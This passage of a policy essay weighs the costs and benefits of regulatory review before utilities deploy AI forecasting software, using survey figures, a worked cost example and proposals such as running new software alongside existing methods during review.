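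Utilities are already slow to adopt new technology. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey*, 84% of utilities took more than a year to move a project from pilot to full use, up from 66% in 2024. Respondents blamed a shortage of skilled staff and a cautious culture, and 87% said that existing regulation limited the returns on innovation. National Grid Partners invests in AI companies that sell to utilities, so it benefits from faster adoption. But the complaint about returns is plausible, because many American regulators pass a utility's savings on to customers at the next price review, which gives the utility little reason to look for savings.

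In the earlier reserve example, an AI forecast that works in all weather reduces customers' losses by about $1,220 an hour, so a year's delay costs them about $10.7 million. If the forecast fails in stressful conditions that make up 10% of the year, it instead increases their losses by about $16.9 million a year.

Suppose a one-year review would certainly catch the bad forecast, which would otherwise go unnoticed for five years and cost customers $84 million. The review is then worth the delay to customers if the chance that the forecast is bad is more than about 11%. If people would notice the problem within a year anyway, the chance would have to be above 39%. A long review therefore makes the most sense for failures that could stay hidden, which are also the ones regulators learn least about from ordinary experience.

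Compliance has other drawbacks. A small water company may have nobody who can write the documents that a large utility's lawyers produce easily, so it might keep its old pump controls. Detailed public reports could also help attackers. If a regulator demands a long account of every chatbot and spreadsheet tool, the regulator's staff will have less time to examine the few programs that set reserves or postpone repairs.

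Some of these objections are really about how to regulate. Participants in Ofgem's July session wanted scrutiny to increase with the stakes, and CSIS suggests shared testing standards and trial schemes that would let operators try software safely before using it widely. A regulator could also let a utility run new software alongside its existing methods during a review, so that the year of waiting produces evidence of how the forecast performs in a storm.
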